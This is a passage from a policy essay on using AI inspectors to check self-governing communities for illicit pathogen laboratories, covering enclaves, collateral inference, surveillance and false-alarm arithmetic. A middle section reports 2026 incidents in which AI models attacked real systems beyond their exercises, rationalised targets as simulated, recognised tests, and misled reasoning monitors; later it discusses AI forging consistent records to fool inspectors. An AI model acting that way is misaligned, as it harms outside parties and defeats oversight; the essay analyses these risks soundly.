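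The signatures and encryption rely on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for anyone to solve in a reasonable time, but such problems can become easier. Engineers once relied on RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys, and now regard keys of that length as too weak. Current enclaves from Intel and Nvidia use signatures based on elliptic curves instead, so that weakness does not break their proofs. But a large enough quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures too, and an AI might find a faster method that runs on ordinary machines. If whoever found such a method kept it secret, a community could not tell that the signatures it relied on had failed.

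This makes it unwise to build an inspectorate around one signature or encryption scheme that nobody can replace, though it does not show that secure schemes are impossible. Signatures are easier to repair, since engineers can switch to a new scheme before the next inspection. Encrypted records are a worse problem, because anyone who copied them on their way to the enclave can keep the copy and read it years later if the encryption is broken, even if the enclave has been wiped. A community would do better to carry its most sensitive files to the machine by hand on a drive and destroy the drive afterwards.

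### What such an inspector could replace

An AI in a secure enclave could make some older safeguards unnecessary for the records it reads. Secrecy agreements and the right to reject individual inspectors exist because human inspectors remember what they see and have loyalties. If the model has no aims of its own, a community could examine the model instead of relying on these safeguards. The AI also wouldn't need to choose records at random. Human inspectors have to open nearly every container in a store to be confident of finding a single falsified one. An AI can read every file without the authority learning more than if the AI had read only one.

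Nuclear inspectors compare this year's measurements with last year's, but an AI inspector whose memory is erased after each inspection would have no earlier measurements to use. To allow this comparison, the community could keep each year's records while the authority keeps a hash of them. At the next inspection, the community would have to produce files that match the hash, so it could not alter the old records without being detected.

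An accused community also needs the reasons behind a YES, because without them it cannot answer the charge and a judge cannot review it. The enclave could release the reasons to the community alone, which could then decide whether to show them to the court. Running the same model again would probably repeat any mistake, so an appeal should rest on different evidence, as the second test does in the scheme for a thousand communities.

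The most important gap is input verification. The enclave's signature proves that a certain program read a certain file, but not that the file describes the real laboratory. A community with a secret laboratory could submit a false set of records, and the AI would report accurately on those records without detecting the laboratory. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem at Tuwaitha, where they checked the declared buildings while weapons work went on in others nearby.

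An AI that reads everything can make such a fraud harder. It can compare the laboratory's books with its electricity bills, waste collections and suppliers' sales records, so a forger has to make all of them agree. This works best when outsiders have signed their own records, as in the scheme that Chiesa and colleagues propose, because the community cannot alter those. The comparison still cannot reveal equipment that a member built at home or a culture that a visitor brought in a pocket.

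Instruments can sign their readings too, but a signed image from a genuine camera may still show the wrong freezer. Someone has to put the camera in the right place, seal it, and check the building for a second door. Inspectors would still have to take swabs, look for undeclared sites and talk to members in private. For those visits, a community would need the same protections it needs now, including notice, a warrant and managed access. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often stand in for technical methods that are not ready. An enclave cannot replace physical access when inspectors need to check that they have come to the right building.

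## What could a superhuman inspector make worse?

An AI inspector running in an enclave that wipes its memory would protect a community's records better than a human inspector's promise of silence. But the common authority could instead run the same AI outside an enclave, feed it satellite pictures, sales reports and years of stored readings, and keep whatever it found. Inspections between states stayed limited partly because human inspectors missed things, cost money and eventually left.

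### Covers made for human eyes

Under managed access, a host usually puts a sheet over a machine it wants to hide. In the example of the military laboratory with a secret radar coating, the inspectors see a shape under the sheet and move on. They also photograph the room, test the air outside and log the lorries, as the rules allow. A person studying this material would learn little beyond the answer to the question about nerve agent. An AI could compare the outline with every machine on the market, estimate the machine's power from the thickness of its cable, and match the lorries to suppliers. It might work out what the laboratory makes without seeing anything the host chose to cover.

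Collateral inference of this kind adds up clues that are too weak to matter alone. If the clues are independent,

*final odds = starting odds × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × …*

where a clue's strength is how many times more common it is among people with the hidden trait than among everyone else. Suppose one member in 100 of a religious community has privately lost her faith, and ten small habits, such as a late light or an unusual library loan, are each twice as common among such people. One habit raises the chance that a given member is a doubter from 1 to 2 per cent. All ten together raise it to 91 per cent. Real habits overlap, and if the ten amount to only five independent clues, the figure is 24 per cent. No human inspector would collect ten trivial facts about each of 5,000 people, but an AI searching the same records for a laboratory could do it at almost no extra cost.

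In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that better monitoring technology sometimes makes agreements harder to reach, because it also makes spying more effective. Vaynman judges a new technology by how it affects monitoring without the other side's help, whether inspectors can demonstrate control over the information they collect, and how it affects concealment. With an AI inspector, the authority could learn far more about a community from outside, without asking anyone. An enclave would let the authority demonstrate control over the records it receives, but not over its satellite pictures. A community with its own AI might also get better at hiding things.

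Daley describes how these effects can reinforce one another. A party that fears what a clever analyst will infer hands over less data. The other side then becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more access or uses better analysis, which makes the first party more afraid. Daley has in mind an agreement between the United States and China on large AI training runs, where even a series of minimal reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A party must also consider what future systems could infer from data stored today. He concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

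A better analyst could produce a worse check, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a community has 100 files. A human who reads them all has a 40 per cent chance of spotting a hidden laboratory and learns ten unrelated secrets. An AI that reads them all has an 80 per cent chance but learns 50 secrets. If the community will tolerate the loss of only ten secrets, it lets the AI read only 20 files. Assuming that each file is equally and independently likely to reveal the laboratory, the AI's chance of finding it falls to 28 per cent, below the human's 40.

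Unlike Daley's parties, a community under a common charter cannot refuse to sign, but it can keep fewer files. A doctor who expects the inspector's AI to read her notes will write shorter ones, and a council may stop taking minutes. The inspector then has fewer records to check, and the community's medical care and government get worse.

Daley calls his remedy "filterability". The regime should keep the answer about compliance technically and institutionally separate from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore irrelevant information. The inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The designers would have to state in advance what each channel could reveal beyond whether the party complied, then test it against repeated questions and attempts to combine its output with other data. In the invented example, a filter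 that let the AI read all 100 files but leak only ten secrets would restore the 80 per cent chance of detection.

Others are more hopeful that engineers can build such filters. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks new tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or firms reveal their secrets. The Glass Perimeter is a design for doing this in data centres. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that filtering can keep working across a whole regime against a hostile state.

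Filtering is a good reply where the data pass through a channel that both sides designed, but Daley concedes that it cannot restrict what intelligence services infer from other sources. The scheme for a thousand communities relies heavily on one such source, the equipment sellers' reports. The charter could require the authority to run these reports through the same filter, but a community would have trouble checking that nobody had kept a raw copy. It would therefore be safer for the sellers to send the reports straight to a machine that the communities help to guard.

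### When checks cost almost nothing

Yearly quotas on inspections, such as those in New START and at Votkinsk, were easy to enforce because the host saw the inspectors and could count their visits. Even without a quota, an agency with a few hundred inspectors had to leave most places alone most of the time. An AI that can read a community's records in minutes would not have that limit, and the community would not see its inspections to count them.

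The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument for using such a capacity to the full. Under his vulnerable world hypothesis, some future technology may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger powers of policing and government. The most relevant case for communities is a weapon that one person could make from ordinary materials. Deterrence would not be enough, because a few people would use the weapon whatever the penalty. If that were true of one person in a million, a thousand communities of 5,000 people each would contain about five such people.

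Bostrom imagines how a government might stop them. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and an AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world output. At that price, watching a community of 5,000 would cost about $700,000 a year.

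In Bostrom's scenario, a state that refused such surveillance out of respect for privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, only far more dangerous. An authority that accepted this reasoning could not exempt any community, even a monastery. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms. He points out that surveillance could protect despots and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that people who think they are always being recorded may become cautious and conventional. These harms would be especially serious in an archipelago, since its purpose is to let people live in ways their neighbours dislike. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise a few people who would otherwise have done no harm.

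Even if everybody trusted the watchers, errors would build up. In the first round of the thousand-community example, a check that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest communities produced about as many false alarms as true ones. Suppose a superhuman inspector is a hundred times better and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent. With 990 honest communities,

*false alarms in one round = 990 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.1*

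*false alarms in a year of daily rounds = 0.1 × 365 ≈ 36*

If errors on different days are independent, an honest community has a 3.6 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 31 per cent chance in ten years. They may not be independent, because whatever made a brewery look suspicious on Monday will usually still be there on Tuesday. In the extreme case, the inspector judges a community the same way every day. There is then about a one in ten chance that it misjudges even one honest community, but any community it misjudges gets a false alarm every day. The average total is still 36 false alarms a year, but nearly all of them fall on a single community.

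Most of these alarms would come after the inspector had done its most useful work. On the first day, it might catch nine or ten communities that were already cheating and flag hardly any innocent ones. Once the authority had dealt with those, perhaps one community a year would start to cheat, and the inspector would raise about 36 false alarms for each true one.

Checking less often reduces the errors but gives a cheat more time.

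| How often the AI checks every community | False alarms a year | Longest wait for the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.1 | One year |
| Monthly | 1.2 | One month |
| Weekly | 5.1 | One week |
| Daily | 36 | One day |

A legal cap on checks would have to replace the practical one. The charter could set the cap according to the danger, with daily checks for the 200 communities that have declared a laboratory and monthly checks for the other 800. That would produce about eight false alarms a year instead of 36. But an undeclared laboratory could operate for up to a month before the next check, which is long enough to grow a dangerous culture.

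The cap on checks also needs enforcement, because the community wouldn't notice an extra run of a program. The community could hold a single-use key for each permitted check, without which the enclave could not decrypt the records. The authority would need a court order for any further check. The cap must also limit what the inspector may look for. An AI that already reads every invoice to look for fermenters could look for unpaid taxes or banned books in the same pass, and a future official will be able to argue, correctly, that the extra search would add nothing to the cost of the inspection.

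Defenders of constant checking can reasonably reply that scarce inspections were a poor protection, because they limited what inspectors learned as well as how much they intruded. In the thousand-community scheme, a round of random visits would usually miss every cheat, and each visit would put strangers in somebody's infirmary. A daily check that reads a freezer's temperature log and reports one word intrudes less than one human visit in ten years. If a weapon became so easy to make that the penalty no longer mattered, occasional checks would not be enough. That argument justifies frequent checks of the few things such a weapon requires. It justifies watching everything only if the weapon requires nothing in particular, in which case communities would have to accept the tag around the neck.

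### Can the inspector keep to its mandate?

All these figures depend on the inspector following its mandate. Recent tests of AI systems give some reason to doubt that it would, though the tests concerned computer security, not inspection.

In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. An outside partner had built exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards for the tests.

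The investigators found two faults, which they call biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and some kept going when this could harm others. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When investigators replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on.

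Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But single-minded pursuit of an assigned task is itself dangerous in an inspector. A model told to find out whether a community is growing anthrax might break into the clinic's files because they could contain the answer. Even a loyal model could do this if it gave more weight to answering the question than to the limits on how to answer it.

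In a related incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing one of the same models and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This model showed the faults most strongly, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

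When Anthropic recreated its own worst case, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test.

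An authority would want to test its AI inspector before letting it into a thousand communities, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In work behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

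A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. In 43 per cent of the same model's test conversations, Anthropic found internal signs linking the model's awareness of being tested to some choice it made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. On the LessWrong forum, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

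In the worst case, an AI inspector's ability to recognise tests would make them far less likely to expose misreporting. Suppose the inspector misreports one in 100 of the inspections it believes are real, but never one it recognises as a test. If it could not tell tests from real inspections, 300 tests would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If it recognised 96 per cent of the tests, only about 12 would go unrecognised, and the chance would fall to 11 per cent.

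These findings concern 2026 models in artificial exercises, with some safeguards removed, so they do not show how a later system trained for inspection would behave. They still show that today's developers can miss a serious fault before release, as Anthropic says its own tests did, and that a model may exceed the written limits of its task.

The best reply is for an inspectorate to rely more on confinement than on good character. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if its partner's exercises had run without internet access, as intended. An AI in a sealed enclave, with no outside connection and only two permitted answers, cannot break into a clinic to find out more. The authority can also hide its tests among real inspections. A few communities could agree to plant harmless evidence of a violation in their genuine records, so the model would have much less to recognise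 as artificial.

A confined AI can still give a wrong answer, and somebody could arrange for it to do so. UNSCOM is an example of how a government can use an inspectorate's own equipment for spying. With AI, whoever controls the training, the updates or the wording of the question could corrupt every inspection at once. If each human inspector has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, about ten communities in a thousand get a corrupt one, and honest colleagues may notice. If one model inspects all thousand and has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the average harm is the same, but it affects every community at once and there are no honest colleagues to notice. The authority would do better to use several models from different developers, although the findings of Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this would help less than it seems, because such models can share a fault.

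### Contesting a finding that nobody can follow

Suppose the AI reports a violation and the community denies it. A human inspector could testify in court that she saw a fermenter and found spores on its lid, but a superhuman one might rely on a pattern across 40,000 invoices and readings that no judge could check in a lifetime. If it offers a simple explanation instead, that may not be its real reason. In its September assessment, Anthropic admitted that its first report on the incidents, in July, should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written.

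A judge who cannot follow the AI inspector's reasoning may rely on its reputation instead. If she hears that it wrongly flags only one honest community in 10,000, she may think the case is nearly proved. But in the federation that ran daily checks and had already dealt with most of its cheats, about 36 of every 37 alarms were false. The court needs to know what share of similar alarms turned out to be true, which is possible only if someone has investigated enough of them.

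*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous paper about AI in fields such as credit, health care and criminal justice, argues that people should approve a model for one specific use, let independent experts check it, monitor its performance, and keep the power to challenge its results or withdraw approval, rather than require that its inner workings be explainable. This is reasonable advice for deciding whether to use an AI inspector at all, but it helps less with a single accused community. Self-governing communities will produce many unusual cases, such as the only convent that makes its own vaccines, which may be unlike anything in the inspector's record. Good average performance is weak evidence that the inspector is right about such a case.

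The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns detection, judgment and punishment to different bodies, which can make it weak because a suspect's allies can block a decision. A superhuman inspector could create the opposite problem. If an authority let the AI raise the alarm, decide guilt and cut off the electricity, it could punish a community before any person had looked at the case. Daley notes that a cryptographic protocol cannot determine who should judge ambiguous evidence. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on escalating consequences, such as closer inspection and then the loss of market access. For a community, the steps might be a second check, temporary seals, a halt to equipment deliveries, and only then the closure of a laboratory.

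One way to check the AI is to use a rival inspector, built by a different developer and answerable to the communities. Suppose each inspector catches 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of honest communities a day. If their errors are independent and the authority acts only when both flag a community, it catches 90 per cent of cheats, and the 36 false alarms a year fall almost to zero. If the inspectors share half their errors because they were trained on much the same data, about 18 false alarms a year remain. The gain depends on how differently the inspectors fail, and nobody can know that until both have made many errors.

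The other is a human judge, who is slower and understands less but makes errors for different reasons. A court can handle thirty-six cases a year. But judges who usually see the AI proved right in the early years may stop looking closely and later sign whatever it sends them.

The two methods work best together if the court requires the inspector to turn its finding into something people can examine. Evidence can be far harder to find than to recognise. An AI may need 40,000 records to work out that the third freezer in the dairy holds anthrax, but anyone can watch a technician open the freezer and culture a sample. A rival AI can propose other tests that would show whether the accusation or an innocent explanation is right, and the judge can wait for the results. An alarm that leads to no such evidence could justify another look but not a lasting penalty.

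That rule will let some guilty communities go unpunished. If a community sterilised every flask before the seals went on, the AI could still be nearly certain of its guilt, but the court would have no evidence to examine. The authority could partly address this by monitoring the community more closely for a limited time. Some people will think this far too lenient for a pathogen that could kill millions. The arithmetic does not settle whether they are right, but it does show that, in the example, convicting on the alarm alone would punish dozens of innocent communities for each guilty one.

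### Enforcement that never lapses

Human enforcement weakens over time as officials retire and budgets shrink, and rules that no longer make sense fall out of use. Euratom has imposed no recorded penalty since 2006. This decline is a weakness when the rule is good, but it is also how societies get rid of bad rules they lack the votes to repeal.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could end this decay. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because leaders die and successors reinterpret the instructions. An institution run by AI could store its instructions exactly, correct copying errors, and consult an unchanged copy of the original system when new cases arose. If it also had enough power to defend itself, they think it could pursue the same aims for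 millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

An unchanging superhuman inspector would enforce the founders' mistakes as strictly as their good ideas. A limit on fermenter size that made sense in one decade might later prevent communities from making a cheap medicine. A limit on computing would become too loose as algorithms improved, and might become too strict once defences improved. A human inspector can see that a rule has become pointless and stop enforcing it, whereas an unchanging one would keep reporting violations.

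However, permanence can also help the weak. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* discusses agreements that rivals might make before anyone knows who will come out ahead, with AI systems as trusted arbiters and enforcers. A reader commented that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they could. A community has the same worry about the common authority, so it would welcome permanent enforcement of the limit on checks, the ban on new questions and the right to a hearing.

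The charter could therefore keep the ban on lethal pathogens in force until the communities changed it, since a cheat could wait out a ban with an expiry date. But the authority's permission to use a particular model, data source or frequency of checks would end after a few years unless a large majority of communities renewed it. Forethought also suggests a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. A court with that power could free later generations from a founders' error, provided that people, not the inspecting AI, decide what counts as an error.

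### When the inspected have AI too

A community may have capable AI of its own, and Daley points out that AI improves evasion as well as monitoring. False books used to fail because no forger could keep thousands of invoices, power readings and waste records consistent. An AI could keep them consistent and tailor them to the inspector's habits. In its September assessment, Anthropic tested AI monitors that read other models' written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the systems under attack were simulated. A community's AI might similarly persuade an inspector that a suspicious purchase was innocent. It would be harder to mislead an inspector who also relied on records signed by outsiders and had someone open the freezers.

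An honest community could use the same ability to defend itself. Its AI could look for an innocent explanation for an alarm, read the log of everything the enclave released, and notice when the authority began to single out one family or belief in its questions. This might protect a commune without lawyers or a microbiologist better than any right in the charter.

The contest would still be unequal, because the authority would probably have more computing power and a newer model. A fair rule would give any accused community the use of a model as capable as the inspector's, at public expense. But a model capable of refuting a charge of growing a lethal virus might also be capable of explaining how to grow one, and a common rule may forbid communities to hold such a system. The defending model could instead run in an enclave controlled by the court, with access to the inspector's evidence and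 permission to release only its argument. The accused community would then depend on the court to ensure that the model was trustworthy.
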